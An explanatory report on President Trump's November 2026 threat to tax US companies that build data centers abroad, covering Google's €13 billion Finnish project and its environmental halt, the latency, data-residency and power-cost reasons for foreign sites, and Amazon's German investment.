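# Trump's November 2026 threat to tax US companies that build AI data centers abroad

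## What did Trump threaten, and what has happened since?

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad. He spoke at a White House press briefing the day after a summit with China's Xi Jinping and Russia's Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. He named no rate, start date or law that would allow the tax, and said he had not yet told his own officials about it. No order, bill or official explanation appears to have followed in the two weeks since.

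A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Ordinary data centers run websites, email and company databases. Those behind the current building boom hold AI chips, which are processors made for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, makes the best-known ones. Training creates a model and can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users, for instance when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity because no customer is waiting for a response, while inference often has to answer people within seconds. The companies that run the largest cloud computing services, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. They measure their computing capacity, or compute, in chips or in the electric power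 the chips draw. For the largest campuses, the usual unit is the gigawatt, which is one billion watts.

### The remarks

Trump was inconsistent about whether companies could build data centers abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying at the briefing, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," and then immediately, "If they do that, they can." He then said that companies that did so would be taxed.

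The first sentence describes a ban, while the second would let companies build abroad if they pay. A ban would stop a project no matter how much the company was willing to pay, and the government would collect nothing. If there were a tax instead, a company would still build if the site was worth more than the charge. A high enough tax would work much like a ban, which is probably the easiest way to reconcile the two sentences, but other phrases from the briefing don't fit this reading as well. The Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) also quotes Trump promising "tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it". A penalty for trying could fall on a company that has bought land but hasn't started building. When Trump discussed his one example, a project in Finland, he spoke of not allowing it and did not mention a price.

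News outlets differed on whether to emphasize the threat to block the companies or the threat to tax them. Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers* (2026), a comparison of news coverage, lists a New York Times headline about a threat to "bar" the companies and a Washington Post headline about "penalties". Bragg's Axios article, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026), said in one sentence that Trump would block the companies, or tax them if they went ahead.

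Trump presented the idea as new. "I haven't even said that to my people," he told the reporters, adding, "But I'm telling them now." If he meant that literally, Vance and Rubio learned of it when the press did. Nobody seems to have drafted the wording, so it is a little risky to read much into its details.

Trump's main reason was China. He said the United States would keep data centers from going abroad "because China will take all of them". He did not explain the phrase. It could mean that China would win the projects for its own territory, or that Chinese companies would end up using the computing power wherever it was located, and the two fears call for different remedies. According to Mollman's report, he also argued that the data centers and the jobs they create should stay in the United States. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) quotes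 him as saying that letting chipmaking move overseas "was very destructive to our country". He evidently sees data centers as the next industry that could leave.

### What Trump left open

At least six details are missing, so a company with a foreign site could not tell from any of this whether it would owe tax, or how much.

- The rate, and what it would apply to. A charge on the cost of construction would hit a half-finished campus hardest. A charge on yearly profits would hit a busy, established one.
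- The start date. Large data centers take years to plan and build, so a great deal depends on whether the tax would reach projects with signed contracts.
- The legal authority. Congress sets federal taxes, and as Bragg pointed out, Trump did not specify whether he would go to Congress or rely on powers he already has.
- Existing sites. The verb "build" suggests new ones only, but a company that adds a hall to a ten-year-old campus is also building.
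- Whether only AI sites count. The Associated Press wrote of artificial intelligence data centers, while in the sentences it quoted Trump spoke simply of "data centers". A hyperscaler may run AI and ordinary cloud services on the same campus.
- Leasing. A US company can get foreign capacity by renting it, in a building that a local developer puts up and owns. If renting does not count as building, the tax would be easy to avoid, and if it does count, the tax would reach many more companies.

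Trump's reported remarks include no exception for allies, and the one example, Finland, is a NATO member. He therefore seems to have meant all "other countries", though a written policy could easily be narrower.

### The week before the threat

Trump gave the briefing at the end of a trip to Asia during which he had discussed AI with both rivals and partners. CBS News noted that it was his first press conference since Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections. It also noted that the Shenzhen meeting was the first ever between the heads of state of the United States, China and Russia. Trump called his relationship with the other two leaders "fantastic".

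Trump and Xi publicly differed on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum for Asia-Pacific economies. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi wanted the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks together and to keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

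Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI. Wanting an arrangement between two countries is compatible with refusing worldwide rules, especially for someone who thinks, as Trump told the briefing, that after the United States and China "there really is no third place". Stan reports that Trump gave no details about what the guardrails would be.

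Whether China has confirmed the agreement is unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) carried a version of the claim on 19 November, before the briefing, but BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and the origin of the phrase "minimum guardrails" is uncertain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two presidents agreed in September to open a channel for talks on AI safety. Guardrails would go further than talks, because they limit what somebody may do. For now it seems safest to treat the guardrails as Trump's account of a conversation, and Xi's public appeal for cooperation as a reason to think the account has some basis.

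The White House said in September that, at the same meeting, Trump and Xi had both accepted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump repeated on 20 November that Xi had embraced it, Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it, shortened to SI, as a name for advanced AI in general. So when Trump argued for keeping data centers at home by saying "Whoever wins SI wins", he was making a claim about the whole AI industry, not necessarily about AI that far surpasses people.

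Trump told reporters that Xi respected American achievements in SI and had congratulated the United States on them. In the same session, he gave China as the reason American companies must not build abroad. Bragg described him as seeming torn between praise for Xi and warnings about China. The two can be compatible, since governments do negotiate with rivals they are trying to outbuild, but Trump did not explain in the reported remarks how he reconciles them.

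His dealings with partner countries that week raise a similar difficulty. On 17 November, in Manila, Trump met the leaders of Australia, India and Japan, the other members of the Quad, a group concerned with security and economic ties in the Indo-Pacific. *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026) reports that he announced there that the group would launch an AI accelerator and spend more than $85 million to widen access to "trusted" AI across the region. He said he wanted the technology "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests".

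By the briefing three days later, Trump's emphasis had shifted. He described the project as a "quad SI accelerator" that would align the four countries to develop superintelligence, but said the United States would join only "on a limited basis" because "we're keeping it in this country." He did not tell reporters how the four partners would divide the work or what research Washington would share, according to *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

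The two announcements seem to conflict. A US company that built a data center near Mumbai or Osaka to run American models for local customers would widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, which is roughly what the $85 million is for. Taken literally, Trump's 20 November remarks mean the company would also owe a tremendous tax. An exemption for Quad members would resolve the conflict, but nothing in the reported remarks suggests one.

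Trump has described the tax on foreign data centers only in a few spoken sentences, whereas two other measures from the same week have written texts that lawyers can read and companies can plan around. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules on using advanced US chips remotely from another country. According to Semblen's summary, data centers anywhere in the world now need a US license to provide large volumes of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed territories. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House.

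### What has followed

The official response so far amounts to one document. The record since the briefing runs as follows.

- 20 November, evening in Washington. The White House published its written summary of the briefing, The White House's *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026). It repeats the remarks on data centers, Stan reports, but none of the White House's releases from that Friday sets out a policy.
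- 21 November. Press reports still had no details of the tax. MercoPress, a South American news agency, wrote that Trump had in mind "tariffs or other levies" and predicted opposition from the companies and from Congress, according to Semblen's summary. Tariffs would be a different instrument again, and the sentences quoted from the briefing do not mention them.
- 22 November. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, carried a syndicated report of the threat, with the argument that it would help the American AI industry compete with China's. By then Semblen had counted 40 articles and posts from 35 sources, all going back to the same few sentences.
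- 23 November. Hale (2026), in *We're going to keep it all in this country*, a report for the technology site TechRadar, presented Trump as looking to ban the projects. It appears to be the latest news report on the threat itself.
- 24 November to 5 December. No executive order, bill, clarification by an official or repetition of the threat has come to light.

The White House summary of the briefing suggests that Trump did not simply misspeak, because his staff had several hours to remove or soften the passage and kept it in. The website that carries the summary also lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities, so the aim behind the tax is official policy, although the tax itself is not. But a summary of a press briefing does not bind companies or instruct any agency to draft anything. Its headline promotes "Deal-Making on Healthcare" and does not mention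 data centers.

As far as the public record shows, Trump has neither withdrawn the threat nor taken a step toward carrying it out. The quiet since 23 November is weak evidence of whether he will act, because two weeks is a short time to write a tax and these two included Thanksgiving. Officials who first heard of the plan on television, or while standing at a lectern beside him, may still be working out what it is. They may also be waiting for him to lose interest.

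## Why did Trump single out a project in Finland?

Trump has not explained why he picked Finland as his example, but he was almost certainly talking about Google. In September the company announced its largest investment in Europe, €13 billion for data centers at four Finnish sites, and five days later Trump publicly complained about it. He claimed Google was going to Finland only because US permits were too hard to get, though Google does not seem to have given that reason. By the time he threatened in November to stop the project, a Finnish agency had halted work at two of the four sites because Google had cleared forest there before finishing an environmental assessment.

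### Google's plan

On 9 September 2026, Google (2026) announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in digital infrastructure in Finland during 2027 and 2028. Part of the money is for Hamina, on the south coast, where Google bought a former paper mill in 2009 and turned it into a data center. The rest is for Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala, much further north. In a Reuters report, *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure*, Lehto described these as three new data centers.

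The new sites are large. Google's Finnish subsidiary, Tuike Finland, planned nine server buildings on about 571 hectares at Muhos, according to the regional environmental authority, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus. It also planned eight buildings on 405 hectares at Kajaani, according to *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025), a statement by Luonnonvarakeskus, Finland's natural resources institute.

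Google announced several electricity deals at the same time. The most important is with Fortum, the Finnish energy company that runs the Loviisa nuclear power plant near Hamina. Loviisa provides about 10% of Finland's electricity, but it needs more investment to run past 2030. Google signed a 22-year contract to buy power, which gives Fortum the steady income it needs to make that investment. The two companies will also look into building new reactors at Loviisa, but so far they have signed only a memorandum of understanding, which normally commits neither side to build anything. New contracts with two wind developers bring the wind capacity that Google supports to 629 megawatts. A 94-megawatt battery near Kajaani should start operating in late 2027. Google did not say in the announcement how much power the four sites would draw.

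Jobs are part of Trump's case for keeping data centers at home. Google expects construction to support more than 37,000 jobs across Finland in 2027 and 2028, about 16,000 of them in the construction industry. Once the sites are running, it expects them to support 7,000 jobs a year, including jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. Google did not say how many people would work at the data centers themselves. These projections may well be generous, since Google is describing its own project. Even by Google's figures, at least four in five of the jobs would disappear after construction.

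Google also expects the construction phase to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's GDP. That is €7.2 billion over two years, a little more than half of what Google plans to spend. Much of the difference is presumably the cost of imported equipment such as servers and chips, and some of that money would go to American companies.

### Trump's complaint in September

On 14 September Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was "not happy" about the plan and wanted Google to change its mind. According to *Trump* (2026), a report in the northern Finnish newspaper Kaleva, he described the project in the post as a massive plant that Google wanted to build in Finland only because it found the US permit process too difficult. He also predicted in the post that AI and data centers would be the biggest engine of economic growth in history.

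It isn't clear whether Trump meant that Google had given this reason or that he had worked it out himself. The Finnish news agency STT, which supplied Kaleva's report, treated it as his own opinion.

Google gave other reasons in public. It said in its announcement that building in the north would let it use existing power lines close to carbon-free electricity, reducing the need for new ones. Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, who runs the national grid company Fingrid, agreed in the same document that the north had significant spare grid capacity for new users. Koley (2026), the Google vice president in charge of its global infrastructure, attributed the investment to growing demand for services such as Search, Maps and Gemini in a blog post, *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*. Neither text mentions US permits. Lehto, writing for Reuters, explained that the Nordic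 countries attract data centers because they have stable grids and cold air, which makes servers cheaper to cool.

No public statement by Google supporting Trump's version has come to light. This is weak evidence about the company's motives, since Google was unlikely to complain about American permits at an event with Finnish ministers, and its executives may have told Trump something different in private. But the word "only" is hard to defend. Google had been in Hamina for more than 15 years, and it said the new sites would serve European people and businesses. The official assessment of the Kajaani site was under way in August 2025, more than a year before the announcement. US permits could still have been one reason among several.

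Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo told reporters in parliament the day after the post that he was not very worried, according to Suopanki (2026), in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*. He argued that the investment was good for both countries, and he saw no possibility of Google withdrawing because it had large contracts and commitments in Finland. He read the post as a message to an American audience, meant to improve conditions for investment in the United States.

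President Alexander Stubb, who handles much of Finland's foreign policy, told the news agency AFP the same day that Google's investments would be good for relations between Finland and the United States, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026). He described Trump as headstrong and their relationship as pragmatic, and credited Trump with getting NATO members to spend more on defense.

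Orpo's reading seems plausible for September. If American permits drive companies abroad, the remedy is to fix the permits. Trump asked Google to reconsider but did not threaten it.

### The halt at Muhos and Kajaani

Google's first serious obstacle came from the Finnish authorities. On 6 October the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority (LVV) told Tuike Finland to stop preparing the ground at Muhos and Kajaani. Demokraatti's *Viranomainen pysäytti Googlen työmaat Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa* (2026) reports that the company had to stop all forest clearing and earthmoving immediately, and by 23 October at the latest. It could continue planning. LVV formally called on the company to stop and invited it to explain in writing, but the agency could use coercive measures if Tuike Finland did not comply.

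The dispute was about when Google began work. Both projects need an environmental impact assessment, a study of what a project would do to its surroundings, and Tuike Finland had started work on the ground before the assessments were complete. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) quotes Tommi Muilu, the head of LVV's environmental department, as saying that the company had already removed trees, stripped topsoil, built site roads and storage areas, and changed ditches and culverts. He argued that this work has effects of its own, and that identifying such effects in advance is one of the main purposes of an assessment.

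Google had cleared more than 530 hectares (5.3 square kilometers) of forest at the two sites, according to All Things Nordic's *Google’s Finnish Data-centre Expansion Has Become an Environmental Test Case* (2026). That is more than half of the combined area in the planning documents. Hong cites The Guardian's estimate of 250,000 trees for Muhos alone.

Mari Annala of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation thought Google might have broken several laws at Muhos (Salmela and Pekki, *Luonnonsuojeluliiton Mari Annala epäilee, että Google on rikkonut jopa useita lakeja Muhoksella*, 9 October 2026). LVV stated a narrower suspicion, that the developer had disturbed too much land before the assessments were ready.

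By 12 October, Google had told the agency, LVV, that work at both sites had stopped, but it reserved the right to carry out "stabilization work" if LVV allowed it, according to *Google vastasi viranomaiselle* (Koskela, 2026). All Things Nordic reports that the company also apologized.

The halt lasts until the assessments are finished, which could easily take half a year, according to *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* (Kallio, 2026). Half a year from October would mean no groundwork until about April 2027, several months into the two years in which Google plans to spend its €13 billion. The halt does not cover Hamina and Vaala, so some of the spending could go ahead on time.

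EconoTimes' *Finland Pauses Major Google Data-Center Site Preparation, Orders Muhos Water Plan* (2026) reported on 24 October that LVV had since given Google until 5 November to produce a water plan for Muhos that included independent monitoring. The site lies beside the Oulujoki river, so LVV was probably concerned about runoff from the stripped ground. No later report has emerged of the groundwork resuming, and the halt was probably still in force in early December.

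The clearing also gave Finnish opponents of data centers a good example. By late October, more than 96,000 people had signed a citizens' initiative calling for tighter control of the industry, Hong reports. The signatories want lawmakers to ensure that data centers do not raise electricity prices or endanger the power supply. They also want a "data center fee" to compensate communities for environmental damage and the use of resources. If parliament adopted the fee and Trump imposed his tax, a US company could have to pay both governments for the same data center.

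### The November remark

On 20 November, Trump brought up Finland again. He told reporters that "they" now wanted to build a data center there and that the United States would not allow it, according to Cedar News' *Trump ei halua yritysten rakentavan datakeskuksia ulkomaille, mainitsi myös Suomen* (2026), a repost of a story in the Finnish daily Helsingin Sanomat. Stan points out that Trump did not name the company. Google fits best, because its plan was recent and very large, and Trump had already objected to it by name. He does not seem to have had the project's details in mind, since he spoke of a single data center, as he had spoken of a single plant in September, although Google plans three new sites and an expansion.

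In September, Trump had blamed the American permit process and asked Google to reconsider. In November, he gave China as his main reason and threatened a tax. Orpo's view that Trump was talking to a domestic audience is harder to apply to the November threat, because a tax on building in Finland would not make American permits easier to get. The threat could still be a way to pressure Google.

Finnish newspapers reported the remark the same evening. The next day the tabloid Ilta-Sanomat asked a professor why Trump had brought up Finland and what might follow, and commented that the managers of Google's Finnish project had plenty to think about, according to Cedar News' *Professori arvioi* (2026). Google, the Finnish government and the four municipalities do not appear to have responded publicly to the November threat. The municipalities' leaders had all praised the investment in Google's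 September announcement. Kimmo Hinno, the town manager of Muhos, called it "a landmark moment", and Minna Kärkkäinen, the mayor of Vaala, hoped it would bring a wider range of businesses to the municipality.

They may see little reason to answer such a vague threat. Google has given no sign of leaving. In October, when it had a convenient excuse to drop the northern sites, it asked to keep the option of stabilizing the ground. Orpo's argument about contracts has some merit, because Google has promised to buy Finnish power for 22 years. But that contract alone would not commit Google to Muhos or Kajaani, since the company will still need electricity in Hamina.

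So far, only Finnish environmental law has stopped any of Google's construction in Finland, and it did so more than six weeks before Trump's threat. This counts against the idea that Google went there for an easy way around permits. Business Finland, the government's trade and investment agency, had helped find locations for Google's data centers, and the prime minister had welcomed the investment, but another government agency still halted the work. Trump could be right that Finland is easier overall, since the half-year delay may be shorter than the wait for a comparable site in the United States. But Google knows it can end the Finnish delay by finishing the assessments, while Trump has not said how it could avoid the tax without giving up the project.

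## Why do US companies build data centers in other countries?

US companies build data centers abroad for four main reasons. Some services work badly from far away, some data can't legally leave a country or region, cloud customers want copies in places that won't fail together, and a foreign site can sometimes get electricity sooner or more cheaply. The first three reasons apply mostly to inference and ordinary cloud services. Companies train models abroad mainly for the fourth reason, so they could usually do it in the US if they could get the power there.

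Inference probably uses most of the computing power devoted to AI. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, cites estimates of as much as 80% to 90%. A lot of inference works well from another continent, so the share of foreign AI capacity that has to stay where it is may be smaller.

### Delay

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Virginia, the world's biggest data center hub, is about 7,000 kilometers from Helsinki, so a signal between them takes at least 35 milliseconds (ms) each way, or 70 ms for the round trip. Better servers and software can't reduce that minimum.

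Real networks are slower because cables don't follow the shortest route and equipment along the way adds time. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* lists median round-trip times from Virginia for June 2025 of about 115 ms to Sweden, 100 ms to eastern Norway, and 85 ms to the Netherlands.

A Nordic data center saves most Europeans less time than these figures suggest, because their requests still have to cross Europe. The round trip from Microsoft's Frankfurt region is 36 ms to Sweden and about 93 ms to Virginia, so using the Swedish site instead would save a German user a little under 60 ms. It would save a user in London about 40 ms.

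Someone typing questions to a chatbot would hardly notice the delay from using a data center in another region. According to *SkyWalker* (2025), a paper on running language models in several regions, a small model on a modest chip might need 300 ms to read a prompt of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) before it starts to answer. Sending the request to another region typically adds up to 200 ms. The answer then arrives as a stream, so the user mostly experiences the added delay only once.

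A nearby data center can even be slower than a distant one if it is busy. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) timed more than 900,000 short requests to an AI model in Amazon's data centers around the world. The nearest site usually responded fastest. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile response time, which measures the slower responses, was lowest at a site on another continent. Martin and Dogar think the local sites had queues, although they couldn't see inside Amazon's systems. They used a small, older model, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

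Distance causes longer delays when a program has to make many requests in a row, each depending on the last. Forty round trips between Virginia and Sweden would take 4.6 seconds. An office application in Virginia with its database in Sweden could easily have this problem, and so could AI agents, which often call a model many times to finish one task. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* predicts that agents will cause inference to move closer to users, although Cisco sells networking equipment and has an interest in the prediction. A company can avoid much of the delay by running the agent in the same building as the model, but only if the files and tools the agent needs are there too.

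Live conversation is also sensitive to delay. Zhang and McDonald (2026) write in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* that people hear network delay as awkward pauses and clipped interruptions. OpenAI reduces the delay partly by using relays around the world, which bring a user's audio onto its network near the user. The relays only forward data, so they need far less equipment than an AI data center.

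A few services need a computer very close by. Brookings' *The future of data centers* gives autonomous vehicles, stock trading and factories as examples. A data center in northern Finland would be of little use to a factory in Bavaria, so these services are a reason to build many small data centers in different places rather than a few huge ones.

Delay explains only a small part of the foreign AI boom for now. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) conclude in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that delay isn't a significant factor in most uses of AI, though they expect it to matter more as live translation and industrial robots spread. It doesn't affect training at all, or inference that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing a company's archive overnight.

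### Data residency

Data residency is a legal or contractual duty to store or process data within a given country or region. The rules vary widely.

- Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store data on domestic payments only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but they have to delete the foreign copy within a day.
- French government bodies that put especially sensitive data on a commercial cloud must use a service that meets a security standard called SecNumCloud or a European equivalent. SecNumCloud requires the provider to store and process customers' data in the European Union, and it limits non-European ownership of the provider.
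- The US Defense Department generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data on US territory unless an official authorizes another location.

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, sets conditions for sending personal data outside Europe, and many businesses find it simpler to keep the data in Europe. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) gives the GDPR as an example of a rule on where companies can place data, though the law doesn't require them to keep personal data in Europe.

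A US company can't sell a service covered by a strict data localization rule unless it has a data center in the country. If Trump's tax made Amazon close a site that handles Indian payments, the work would go to another provider in India rather than to Virginia. Atlas Gridwatch (2026), a personal website about data centers, describes local cloud regions as a way for the largest cloud companies to avoid losing such customers.

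Governments also use these rules to attract investment. The International Energy Agency reports in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have only 9% of global data center capacity, and that countries have responded with tax incentives and data localization rules. Governments that want this investment are unlikely to drop the rules just because American companies would prefer to serve customers there from the United States.

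Data residency rules affect training much less. They can matter when a customer wants to adapt a model using records that cannot legally leave the country, such as patient files. But a company training a general model can usually choose where to do it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that copyright law may make it difficult to train the most advanced models in some countries.

### Sovereign cloud and the CLOUD Act

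Many European customers want "digital sovereignty" as well as a server in Europe. *The New AI Corridor* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) defines digital sovereignty as not depending wholly on US technology giants for AI infrastructure, cloud services and sensitive data. Providers of "sovereign" cloud services promise some of this independence, usually by keeping the data and the people who run the service in Europe.

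One reason is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could make Microsoft hand over emails it had stored in Ireland. The act requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Investigators still need the proper legal order, which is normally a judge's warrant if they want the contents of messages. In some cases the company can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand because it conflicts with foreign law.

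The test is therefore who controls the data. A German company that rents space in Microsoft's Frankfurt data center can satisfy a rule about where its data is stored and still have that data within reach of a US warrant. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

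Encryption helps if only the customer has the key, because any data the provider hands over will be scrambled. This works well for storage but is harder with AI, since a model normally has to process the readable text to answer a question about it.

A stronger protection is to put a European company in charge. Thales, a French defense and technology company, controls S3NS, a cloud provider that uses Google's technology in France. Such arrangements complicate Trump's threat, because it's unclear whether a US company "builds" a data center when it supplies software to a French company.

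Europeans also worry about losing access to AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that sanctions, export controls or a change in company policy could cut off countries that rely on remote AI services. A local data center doesn't remove this risk, because AI systems need frequent updates from their American developers, but it gives the host government a facility it can inspect, regulate and tax. If a US president tells American companies where they may build, Europeans will probably worry more, and European cloud companies could benefit.

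### Copies in separate regions

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions and encourage important customers to use more than one as a backup. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted websites and apps around the world. Physical attacks have also become a concern. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. A backup in a neighboring country therefore isn't always far enough away.

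Distance also slows copying between data centers. If a bank wants two copies of its accounts to match at every moment, each change has to wait until the second site confirms it. That takes about 10 ms between Microsoft's two Virginia regions, but it would take 115 ms between Virginia and Sweden. Companies therefore tend to keep an exact copy nearby and a slightly older one further away.

Companies need foreign backup sites mainly because of data residency rules. A customer whose data must stay in the EU needs its backup there too, so each such rule creates demand for at least two sites. American customers can keep their backups in the United States, where Microsoft lists nine regions. Virginia and Arizona, for example, are far enough apart that few disasters would hit both.

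Reliability matters less for training because a company can save a model's progress at intervals and restart from the last saved point, losing some hours of work without losing customers. Inference providers do benefit from having several regions, partly because, as *SkyWalker* notes, this makes them less vulnerable to a shortage of AI chips in any one region.

### Power and cost

Electricity matters for both training and inference. Finland offers cheap power and cold air, but how fast a data center can be built there seems to matter more than either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, including Finland and the United States, and found that the American one would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

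Doubling the US electricity price would cut that value by $441 million, and a 50% increase would cut it by $221 million. By the same arithmetic, a site where electricity cost half the US price would gain about $220 million, or a little over 2%. The effect is small because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model, while chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

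Cooling costs $60 million more in a hot climate than in a cool one like Finland's. Large cloud companies have already made their cooling efficient. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale data center and over 30% in less efficient corporate ones.

Each year of delay costs about $550 million, more than Finland's cheap power and cold air could plausibly save. A typical US project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, though this varies widely, and a Finnish one probably takes two to three years. New power sources can connect to the Texas grid in two to three years, but typically take five to seven elsewhere in the US. Many US developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site.

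By these figures, the average American site is slightly better than the average Finnish one. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The model's numbers are rough because much of the real data is confidential. Companies also compare specific sites rather than national averages, so a Finnish site with a power line ready is worth more to them than a Virginian one that has to wait five years for one.

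Finland's advantage may not last. By August, the grid company Fingrid had received preliminary enquiries for 100 gigawatts of data centers, six times the country's peak demand (Kuikka, *Datakeskuksiin hurjat 100 GW:n alustavat kyselyt, paljastaa Fingrid Vaasassa*, 2026). Most of those projects will presumably never be built. *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (Helsinki Times, 2026) gives a more realistic forecast, in which capacity grows from about 450 megawatts this year to between 1,953 and 3,368 megawatts by 2030. In October, Finland ended first-come, first-served grid connections for data centers above 10 megawatts unless they generate power locally (Udinmwen, *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority*, 2026). Fingrid's head of grid planning has also said electricity prices could rise if companies build a large share of the planned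 data centers (InternetUA, *У Фінляндії зростає критика дата-центрів через споживання електроенергії*, 2026).

Some companies build data centers abroad to serve Americans, almost entirely because of cost and power. The New Republic lists cheap land, renewable power and short distances to US users among the attractions of Mexico and Latin America. On Microsoft's network, data takes 23 ms to make a round trip between central Mexico and Texas, compared with roughly 70 ms between Virginia and the West Coast.

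### Which capacity could move

The table sorts foreign data center capacity by whether it would serve the same purpose if it were in the United States, assuming an American site with enough power is available.

| Work | Could it move to the US? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training general AI models | Yes | None, apart from the time it takes to get power |
| Inference nobody is waiting for | Yes, if the data may leave | Residency rules for some customers |
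| Text chatbots for foreign users | Mostly | Slightly slower answers; some contracts require local processing |
| Live voice services | Partly | Noticeable pauses, which local relays can reduce |
| Business software with a foreign database | Only together with the database | Many round trips, and often residency rules |
| Factory control and stock trading | No | Distance |
| Data under residency rules, including backups | No | Law or contract |

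Google's Finnish project seems to combine work that could be done in the US with work that has to stay in Europe. Much of the computing for Search, Maps and Gemini could run from Virginia with a small delay. Data that European customers insist on keeping in the EU has to stay there, but it could go to Sweden or Germany instead of Finland. Samuli Honkapuro, a professor of energy markets at Finland's LUT University, has suggested shifting computing to other countries when Finnish electricity is scarce, InternetUA reports. This would work only for computing that isn't tied to Finland.

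Nobody outside the companies can say how much of their foreign capacity is movable. The IEA complains that even the AI companies that disclose the energy used per query haven't said how they will divide their planned capacity among different kinds of work. Outsiders can't tell from the buildings either, since AI and ordinary cloud work can share a site, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*. The same chips can also train a model one month and answer a French hospital's questions the next. A tax that exempted immovable capacity would therefore depend on what each company does inside its data centers, and officials would need a way to check.

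## Which foreign projects would the threat affect?

Taken literally, Trump's threat covers every new data center that a US company builds abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the most to lose because they are building on several continents, probably at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year each. Oracle and OpenAI mostly rent their foreign capacity, so a tax on "building" might not apply to them, and Meta has few foreign sites. The exposed companies' shares fell on the day of the threat, but so did nearly all AI-related shares, and Google's parent, Alphabet, fell less than the overall market.

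### Amazon's German plan

On 20 October 2026, a month before the threat, Amazon said it would invest more than €16 billion in Germany in 2027. Deutscher gives the sum as €18 billion, which looks like a mistake for $18 billion, about what €16 billion was worth.

Less than a third of the €16 billion that Amazon plans to invest in Germany in 2027 is for data centers. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), will get €4.8 billion to expand its data centers around Frankfurt, according to Stanciuc's *Amazon plans to make a €16bn investment in Germany in 2027* (2026). The Austrian magazine trend also put the share at just under a third in *Amazon investiert 2027 16 Milliarden in Deutschland* (trend.at, 2026).

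The rest covers other businesses. Amazon is upgrading six warehouses, opening a second robotics and AI laboratory in Berlin, and producing more than 15 German shows and films. It has also booked 24 launches with the European rocket company Arianespace for its satellite internet network. *Amazon Plans to Invest More Than €16 Billion in Germany in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Amazon has not said how much each of these will cost. *AWS Bets $18B On Germany AI Data Center Boom Amid Public Backlash* (Haranas, 2026) mistakenly describes the whole $18 billion as spending on AI data centers and infrastructure, although it also mentions the satellites and warehouses.

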